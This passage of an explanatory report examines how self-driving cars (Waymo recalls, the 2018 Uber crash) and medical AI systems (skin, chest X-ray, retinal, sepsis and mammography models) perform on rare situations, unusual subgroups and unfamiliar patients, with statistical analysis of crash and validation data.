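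The study also shows how quickly estimates lose precision in a subgroup. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists. That is 19% more per mile than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many. One crash involved a pedestrian, with an interval from 97% fewer to 69% more. The result for cyclists became clear only in Waymo's longer record, which has 9 injury crashes against an expected 65. Cyclists are among the most common things a city car has to avoid, yet getting a clear result for them took far more than 50 million miles. Neither comparison has a separate figure for wheelchair users.

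### What the mileage shows about deaths

The RAND calculation uses a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated cars in the reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has too few miles to detect a difference. But its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes on surface streets were fatal, not counting any still waiting for a police report.

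An expected count of three and an observed count between zero and three are weak evidence in either direction. The national rate is also the wrong comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, which the crash comparisons leave out, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo's records count its vehicles in crashes. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much by location. By its figures, the human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

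The institute's data offer a closer comparison. In the same urban areas and years, again without freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes, twice the number of deaths that the national rate suggests. If Waymo's true rate were just as high, it would have a 15% chance of being in three or fewer fatal crashes and a 0.25% chance of being in none. Whether the data show that Waymo's rate is lower therefore depends on how many of the three serious crashes were fatal. The human rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes fast suburban roads where Waymo's cars seldom drove.

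At the same rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash, on average, over the 50 million miles that the institute studied, and a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good reason to expect fewer deaths from speeding, drunk driving or phone use. They provide no information about deaths that only an automated car would cause, because the simulations included only crashes that human drivers had.

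### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first federal investigation, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, then turned and drove down the road past the extended stop arm. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought other incidents had probably occurred.

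The Austin school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its latest software changes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

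Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its software has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Waymo replaced the software between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations from the defect and no collisions.

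If this account is right, the fault appeared only when Waymo combined an existing feature for letting buses through with a new way of predicting movement, and a shortage of school buses in the training data wasn't the cause. Testing also failed to catch the defect before the release reached public roads. The recall report doesn't describe the tests the release had passed, so we can't tell whether they left out stopped school buses or included them without producing the fault.

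The incidents continued after the fix, and at least one had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such incident in Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

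Here the car detected in time that it needed help, but the person gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the new software was on every affected car. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that its cars have had no citations since March.

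Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The defective software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period since the fix is nearly a year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 35 school weeks that followed. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. The fix would have helped but left part of the problem in place. A car gets a citation only if an officer or a camera catches it, and schools close for the summer, so cars have had fewer chances to break this law since March than the number of months would suggest. A query isn't a finding of a defect, and the causes of most of the later incidents are still unknown.

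### Flooded roads

The second recall began with a single event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas drove at reduced speed into a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The recall papers, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), state that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

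So the software had detected the water but then made the wrong decision, and the published description doesn't explain why it responded differently on faster roads. It may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping suddenly on a fast road. Another possibility is that it couldn't judge the water's depth, which is hard for a camera or a laser scanner because both detect mainly the surface.

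Waymo had already thought of floods. Two months earlier, it had shown a flooded cul-de-sac among the scenes its new simulator could generate. But cars go slowly in a cul-de-sac, and the recall concerns faster roads. A developer who treats "flood" as one kind of case can test it thoroughly at low speed and miss a fault that appears at higher speeds.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's May letter acknowledging it, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the permanent remedy was still under development. In the meantime, Waymo had narrowed the operational design domain by updating its maps and tightening the weather limits on where its cars may drive. This removes the case from the target population without making the car any better at dealing with it. It is a sound response to a rare case that the software can't handle, provided the company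 can predict where the water will be.

### Closed freeway lanes

Work zones have been a more persistent problem. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone.

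That "and/or" covers two kinds of failure. If a car doesn't recognise a sign or a row of cones as a closure, more examples in the training data may help. If it recognises the closure but gives more weight to avoiding another hazard, engineers have to change how it ranks dangers. Both may have happened, in different incidents or in the same one. Separate evidence suggests that recognition isn't the whole problem. The planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested did badly in simulated work zones even though the simulator gave them the position of every cone.

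These thirteen incidents occurred on only three days, as can happen when many cars share a defect and meet the same conditions. Statistically, they may amount to little more than three independent observations. Fleets differ in this way from human drivers, who misread signs one at a time and for different reasons.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Waymo began installing new software on June 16, but there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

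California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the company's operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. None of the eleven autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November there was no permanent fix, and the interim remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways.

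On the same day, Waymo issued another recall because its cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes the problem as one with intersections that officers control by hand. Waymo had corrected the fault in software before it filed the recall. Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted Waymo's public dataset of unusual situations and found no examples of officers or workers directing traffic. That may be a coincidence, because the public dataset is a tiny part of what Waymo has recorded, and the company doesn't disclose what it trains on.

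### The pedestrian in Tempe

The best-documented fatal failure of an automated car came before all of these, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, outside a crosswalk. A human supervisor sat in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it calculated that a collision was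 imminent, a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent braking for false alarms, used up most of the remaining time.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, but the software wasn't designed to account for it. More recordings of pedestrians wouldn't have helped much while the software had no way to represent this behaviour. The board gave the probable cause as the supervisor's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures.

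Teoh and colleagues identify this crash and one in 2023 as the two that shut down automated-driving programmes. In the 2023 crash, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian. Few people would have thought to list that sequence in advance. In both cases, the developers could have staged the situation with a dummy once they had thought of it.

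### Where the failures came from

It is tempting to blame every failure in an unusual situation on missing data. The documents support that explanation only in part.

| Failure | What the car had detected | Cause, as far as known | Would more examples have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, before the fix | The stopped bus, for which it had slowed or stopped | Planning: a new method of prediction made the car try to get out of the bus's way | Probably more in testing than in training |
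| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | The bus, but it asked for help with the signals | A remote assistant's wrong answer | Perhaps, if the car had learned to read the signals unaided |
| Most other school-bus incidents after the fix | Unknown | Unknown, under investigation | Unknown |
| Flooded road | A lane that might be impassable | Planning: it slowed but didn't stop, for reasons not made public | Unknown |
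| Freeway work zones | In some cases, not the closure | Recognition, priorities or both | Probably, for recognition |
| Tempe, 2018 | An object, with changing classifications | Design: no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks | Not without a change in design |

A shortage of rare examples should affect recognition most, but recognition is a stated cause only for the work zones, and Waymo gives an alternative there. However, these explanations come mainly from Waymo, and a company with so many recorded miles would find it awkward to admit that it lacked data. The distinction in the table is also less clear than it looks, because Waymo's prediction models are trained on data too. A model trained on many more examples of stopped school buses might have learned that they are not waiting to be let through.

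The evidence for a gap is stronger in testing, because whatever checks the developer ran before release missed each of these faults. A coverage test set with a few hundred stopped school buses, in varied traffic, would have had a good chance of exposing a fault that appeared repeatedly within weeks on the road. The test would have had to run the whole driving system over time, because the car could recognise a school bus and a set of photographs would have tested only that.

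### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This argument works for the situations that cause most human crashes, such as another driver running a red light, but not for situations that are too rare, or too rarely harmful, to affect the crash rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and that one illegal pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet about 27,000 stopped school buses. If it passed all of them illegally, it would cause about 2.7 more serious crashes. The total would rise from three to 5.7, still 90% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers. Under these assumptions, random variation could easily obscure the difference between the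 crash records of a fleet that always stopped for school buses and one that never did.

The school-bus defect adds nothing to the crash count, because Waymo knew of no collisions from it. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so a serious crash in the closed lanes of a freeway work zone wouldn't have changed the 95% figure either. The figure also combines every software release since the service began. A fault that lasts nine weeks has little effect on an average over several years, even if the cars were much more dangerous near schools during those weeks.

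This doesn't make the average misleading about what it measures. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver for a trip across Phoenix has good reason to choose the Waymo. But the average doesn't show how often the cars pass a school bus while children are getting on, which a parent in Austin may reasonably want to know.

Answering that requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally. A comparison would ideally use the same counts for human drivers, who were five of the six offenders on January 12. The evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. At one bus every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet 200 a week. If the stops were independent and the software didn't change, 300 stops in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the cars fail less than 1% of the time. That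 many stops would take about ten days during the school term. But the public version of NHTSA's query hides the number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny points out, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

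## How do medical systems perform on rare diseases and unfamiliar patients?

Medical systems are easier to test safely than automated cars, because researchers can run a diagnostic model on stored scans from another hospital without putting anyone at risk. Testing a model on patients from sites that supplied none of its training data is called external validation. Models have often done much worse in external validation than in their developers' own tests, although one of the largest trials of a medical system in routine use went well.

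### How patients get into a dataset

A sick person becomes an example in a dataset only if they see a doctor, the doctor orders a scan or photograph, somebody confirms the diagnosis, and the hospital keeps a record that researchers can use. People drop out at every step, and the ones who remain aren't typical.

Whether people reach a hospital depends on distance, money and how ill they feel. Much medical data comes from university hospitals, where other doctors refer puzzling cases, so a rare disease can be more common in the data than in the population. These datasets tend to lack the early and mild cases that a family doctor sees. Medical datasets also come from few places. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024) notes that a popular collection of chest X-rays comes mainly from one hospital's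 emergency department. It also cites a review in which 49% of studies on detecting lung nodules used the same public dataset or one derived from it.

Doctors order tests when they suspect something. Stanford's skin clinics photograph every lesion they biopsy, and Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built a test set from these photographs for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. The test set has few moles that looked clearly harmless, because doctors seldom biopsy those.

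Requiring a confirmed diagnosis excludes more patients. Sourlos and colleagues explain that the best evidence of whether a lung nodule is cancerous is a biopsy or, if it seems benign, two years of follow-up, and that datasets often have neither. Researchers who keep only confirmed cases lose patients who moved away or whose doctors decided to wait. If they accept radiologists' opinions instead, the labels will be least reliable for the cases that radiologists find hardest.

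Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, warn that hospitals usually compiled their existing collections for some other purpose, which makes bias in how the cases were selected difficult to correct. They recommend taking every case from several laboratories over a period such as a year, and keeping the atypical and imperfect images that the product will have to process in use. The resulting dataset represents the laboratories' work well, but it may include only a handful of patients with a given rare disease, so they also want each important subgroup to be large enough to analyse separately.

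Combining image collections adds diseases but can make a test too easy. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a set of 11,223 retinal photographs pooled from several sources. The photographs of diabetic eye disease came from a source with images 1,024 pixels wide, while the six other classes came from sources with images 512 pixels wide. Width alone separated diabetic eye disease from the other classes with two mistakes. A model trained on this set could score well by learning which source an image came from.

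### Spectrum bias

In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein explained how the choice of patients can make a test look better than it is. Researchers often try a new test first on people who are obviously ill and people who are obviously well, but doctors need it for the patients in between. Spectrum bias is the inflation of a test's measured accuracy that comes from using clear-cut cases.

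It can affect sensitivity, as in the earlier screening example, where sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% once most of the cases were early ones. It can also affect specificity. Suppose a pneumonia detector clears 98% of healthy volunteers but only 70% of people with some other lung disease. If the researchers test it on volunteers, its specificity is 98%. In an emergency department where half the patients without pneumonia have another lung disease, its specificity is

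0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%.

The detector now raises a false alarm for 16% of patients without pneumonia instead of 2%. Correcting for how common pneumonia is, as one does with an enriched test set, wouldn't reveal the higher rate, because the error comes from which people without pneumonia the researchers chose.

### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave an example of hidden stratification, meaning poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

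A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. They may then take another X-ray to check whether it is working, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain.

The researchers examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then split the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. In the table, AUC is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

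| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUC | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The model had probably learned to recognise the chest drains used to treat collapsed lungs, as well as the collapsed lungs themselves. It did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. These patients were a minority in the dataset but aren't rare in an emergency department, where patients arrive before a drain has been inserted.

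A hip-fracture detector in the same study found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. These figures imply that cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures but about 7 of the 12 the detector missed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they will leave out any they don't think of. They can study the model's errors, but may not notice a pattern if it involves only a few patients. Or software can cluster test images that the model represents similarly, so that experts can compare the clusters with the most and fewest errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so an expert would probably have noticed that the model made more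 errors on images without drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters contained nearly the same proportions of the subgroups that mattered.

Developers may be able to deal with a subgroup once they know about it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and marked where each collapsed lung was. Both of its systems had an AUC above 0.94. We can't compare this figure directly with the 0.77 because the patients and images were different, but it shows that a detector can work well on images without drains.

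Subgroup checks don't always find serious problems. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for the model's maker, tested a commercial model that checks whether tubes and catheters are in the right place. The model detected all three main kinds of device with an AUC above 0.99, and its scores for judging their position ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across subtypes. It did worst on thin catheters inserted through the arm, particularly when the tip was in an unusual position near the armpit. The test set had no badly placed tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the model would detect one.

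### Skin diseases that the algorithms had never seen

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin images, held a contest that tested algorithms on unfamiliar diseases. Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). The organisers supplied 25,331 training images of eight conditions, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. All the images were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a lit magnifier that reduces reflections from the skin. Sixty-four teams then submitted diagnoses for 8,238 new images.

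The score was balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each category averaged over all categories, so a category with 50 images counts as much as one with 5,000. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on images from an earlier benchmark, collected mainly in Vienna, but 58.8% on images from Barcelona, which the organisers had chosen to better reflect everyday practice. The training set included images from both collections, so unfamiliarity with the hospital doesn't explain the lower score.

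Some of the Barcelona test images showed conditions missing from the training set, such as eczema, psoriasis, infections and scars. The teams knew this and were supposed to put such images in a ninth category. The median balanced accuracy of all submissions was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images without the ninth category, and 42% with it. The unfamiliar conditions therefore account for about 7 of the 26 points lost, and most of the loss came from familiar conditions in more varied images.

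Still, the 25 best algorithms put only 11% of the images of unfamiliar conditions in the ninth category, about what guessing among nine categories would achieve. They labelled 47.1% as cancer, most often basal cell carcinoma, perhaps because it is pink, like many scars and rashes. A clinic that relied on these answers would do many needless biopsies. In a comparison, 18 dermatologists recognised 26% of the unfamiliar conditions and the algorithms 6%. The top algorithm recognised only 1.6%, although its team had added its own training images of healthy skin, warts and cysts.

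Eczema and psoriasis are common diseases, but they were missing because the images came from clinics that look for skin cancer. Untreated collapsed lungs were scarce for a similar reason, which was the timing of hospital X-rays. The 25 best algorithms also did worse on unusual forms of familiar conditions. They recognised 83% of moles with brown pigment but 35% of those without it, and 71% of melanomas with pigment but 46% of those without it.

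The algorithms did better than the expert dermatologists on most of the conditions in the training set. The top three algorithms recognised 91% of basal cell carcinomas and 76% of moles, compared with 70% and 56% for the dermatologists, who were at some disadvantage because they saw only images and couldn't examine the patients. The algorithms did well on this task, but it was narrower than the one they would face in a clinic.

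### Darker skin and uncommon diseases

Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), their set of 656 photographs from Stanford. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. To compare skin tones fairly, they matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date of photograph. The algorithms classified each lesion as cancerous or not, and the table gives their AUC. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, defines an uncommon disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000 a year.

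| Algorithm | Earlier reported tests | All DDI images | Common diseases only | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. At the threshold chosen on its original data, it detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% (about 11 of 48) of those on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin.

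Removing uncommon diseases recovered between a sixth and a third of the overall fall in AUC. Skin tone doesn't explain the rest, because the algorithms scored only 0.64 to 0.75 on common diseases in people with light skin in the earlier version, which had fewer images. Spectrum bias probably caused much of the remaining fall. Every lesion in DDI had worried a doctor enough to be biopsied, so even the benign ones tended to look suspicious. The type of image also mattered for the HAM 10000 algorithm, which was trained on dermoscopic images but tested on ordinary clinical photographs.

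Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two algorithms whose internals they could access, training them further on DDI images. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the other algorithm's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. A few hundred well-chosen images thus closed the gap between skin tones. Both algorithms still scored well below their original results, and the gain might be smaller at another hospital because they had adapted to Stanford's patients and cameras.

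The researchers had also tried training methods meant to make a model perform equally well on every group. These methods require a group label for each image. The training data didn't record skin tone, so the researchers used the source of each image as a substitute, and the gap remained. *Beyond Metadata* describes the need for group labels as a general weakness of such methods in medical imaging, where these labels are often incomplete or missing.

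Doctors had similar difficulties. Three dermatologists who judged the photographs by majority vote detected 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. They also did worse when uncommon diseases were included. Many training sets use such judgments as labels, so the labels are likely to be less accurate for the patients the datasets under-represent.

The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an average gap of 0.07 in AUC, about half the gap in DDI. It also reports that algorithms did best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphones.

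### Is skin tone or disease the bigger problem?

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases reduce a model's accuracy more than unfamiliar skin tones do. If so, collecting more pictures of cancer on dark skin won't be enough for a clinic whose patients mostly have eczema and infections. They left four image models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representation of the images. They measured the effect of disease by comparing balanced accuracy on skin cancers and similar growths with balanced accuracy on SCIN, a collection of mostly other skin conditions. They used the DDI dataset to measure the effect of skin tone.

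| Model | Cancers and similar growths | Other skin conditions | Fall | Gap between skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin-cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP, trained on many skin diseases | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET, trained on many skin diseases | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3, trained on general photographs | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The conclusion best fits MONET, whose fall is nearly twice its gap between skin tones. DermLIP's fall is only slightly larger than its gap, and DINOv3's is slightly smaller. The columns also aren't quite comparable, because guessing scores 0.50 on the skin-tone test, which has two possible answers, but only 0.14 on the other conditions, which have seven categories. A gap of 0.14 is therefore a bigger share of the possible range on the skin-tone test. On the other hand, the skin-tone gap is the difference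 between the best and worst of three groups with only 55 to 77 test images each, and chance alone would produce some gap. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that the skin-tone test is too small for strong claims.

The results better support the claim that narrow training leaves a model poorly prepared for other diseases. Images of the same unfamiliar condition were hardly more likely than chance to be close together in the cancer-trained model's internal representation. DermLIP grouped them much better. With ten labelled examples per category, a classifier built on DermLIP scored 0.41, compared with 0.19 for one built on the cancer model. A clinic with few labelled images of its own might therefore do best to start from a broadly trained model, although the study did not test this in a clinic.

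Algorithms trained on imperfect public data can also do well with real patients. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* tested a winning algorithm from ISIC's 2020 contest, trained only on public images. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm detected 92 of 95 melanomas (96.8%) among 603 lesions. It cleared only 37.4% of the other lesions and flagged about 318, some of which may have been other skin cancers. Dermatologists were better at telling melanomas from other lesions after seeing its score. But 96% of the 435 participants were White, and fewer than 20 were not. The review also describes a study at eight German hospitals that deliberately included rare subtypes and unusual parts of the body, in which a group of algorithms had higher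 sensitivity but lower specificity than dermatologists.

### Eye screening in Thailand and sepsis warnings in Michigan

Two early tests in real use showed problems that had not appeared in tests on stored images and records. The first involved a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and had matched specialists in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, published in 2020 by Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, describes how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics.

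The system rejected poor-quality photographs without grading them, which happened to 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, sometimes far away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

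Refusing to grade a bad image is safer than guessing, which is what the skin algorithms did with unfamiliar diseases. But a system that rejects a fifth of its images leaves many people without the quick result it was supposed to provide. An accuracy figure that covers only gradable images leaves these people out.

Later results from Thailand were better. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images, with almost the same specificity. The early trouble therefore came more from rooms, cameras and procedures than from the model failing to recognise the disease in Thai patients.

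The second test examined a model that warned hospital staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, which makes record software for hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although little independent evidence had been published on it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

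Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised alerts during 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so an alert added little information.

The model did worse on average at Michigan than at the hospitals where its developers had tested it. Sepsis isn't rare, and the failure wasn't confined to an unusual subgroup. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, and another hospital might get better results. Epic later revised the model, so the Michigan figures are evidence about the old version, and about the danger of adopting a model widely before anyone outside the company has tested it.

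### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

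| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI than without it. Interim results had also shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings.

The 80.5% and 73.8% are the cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers that came to light, and more came to light in the AI group (420 against 355). Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises the percentage without helping anyone. The count of cancers that appeared between screenings avoids this problem, because it includes only those that screening didn't catch. It was 12% lower with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported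 reading is at least as safe as reading by two radiologists and takes less of radiologists' time, but weaker evidence that it prevents missed cancers.

The trial avoided the selection problems that spoil many tests. It enrolled ordinary women who came for screening, before anyone knew who had cancer, and followed them afterwards to find the cancers that both people and software had missed. Screening also suits this kind of system because, as Sourlos and colleagues point out, mammography has a well-defined purpose and a limited range of findings, whereas an abdominal scan may reveal a much wider range.

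We can't tell from the trial how well the system detects rare cancers. If a type makes up 1% of breast cancers, the AI group would have had about four cases. Missing all four would have lowered overall sensitivity by only one percentage point compared with finding them all. Even if screening had found all four, its true sensitivity for that type could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) names several rare types, including metaplastic and secretory cancers, and cautions against assuming that a screening system works on them unless someone has tested it on them. Between 0.5% and 1% of breast cancers occur in men, whom screening programmes don't invite.

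The result also may not hold in other countries. The trial used one AI product with one make of mammography machine, and the researchers didn't record ethnicity. The radiologists were mostly experienced, so a clinic with less experienced staff might benefit more from the software or might be slower to notice its mistakes. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't test the software working alone.

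### Recent models and rare diseases

General-purpose models that analyze images and respond in text have made it much easier to ask for a diagnosis, but many tests of them on unusual patients are small. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a test by Patel Housley and colleagues in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, detected 100% of melanomas on light skin and 43% on dark skin. The 95% intervals are 57% to 100% for light skin and 16% to 75% for dark skin, which is what one would expect from detecting five of five melanomas on light skin and three of seven on dark skin. Results from so few patients can't establish how large the gap is, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

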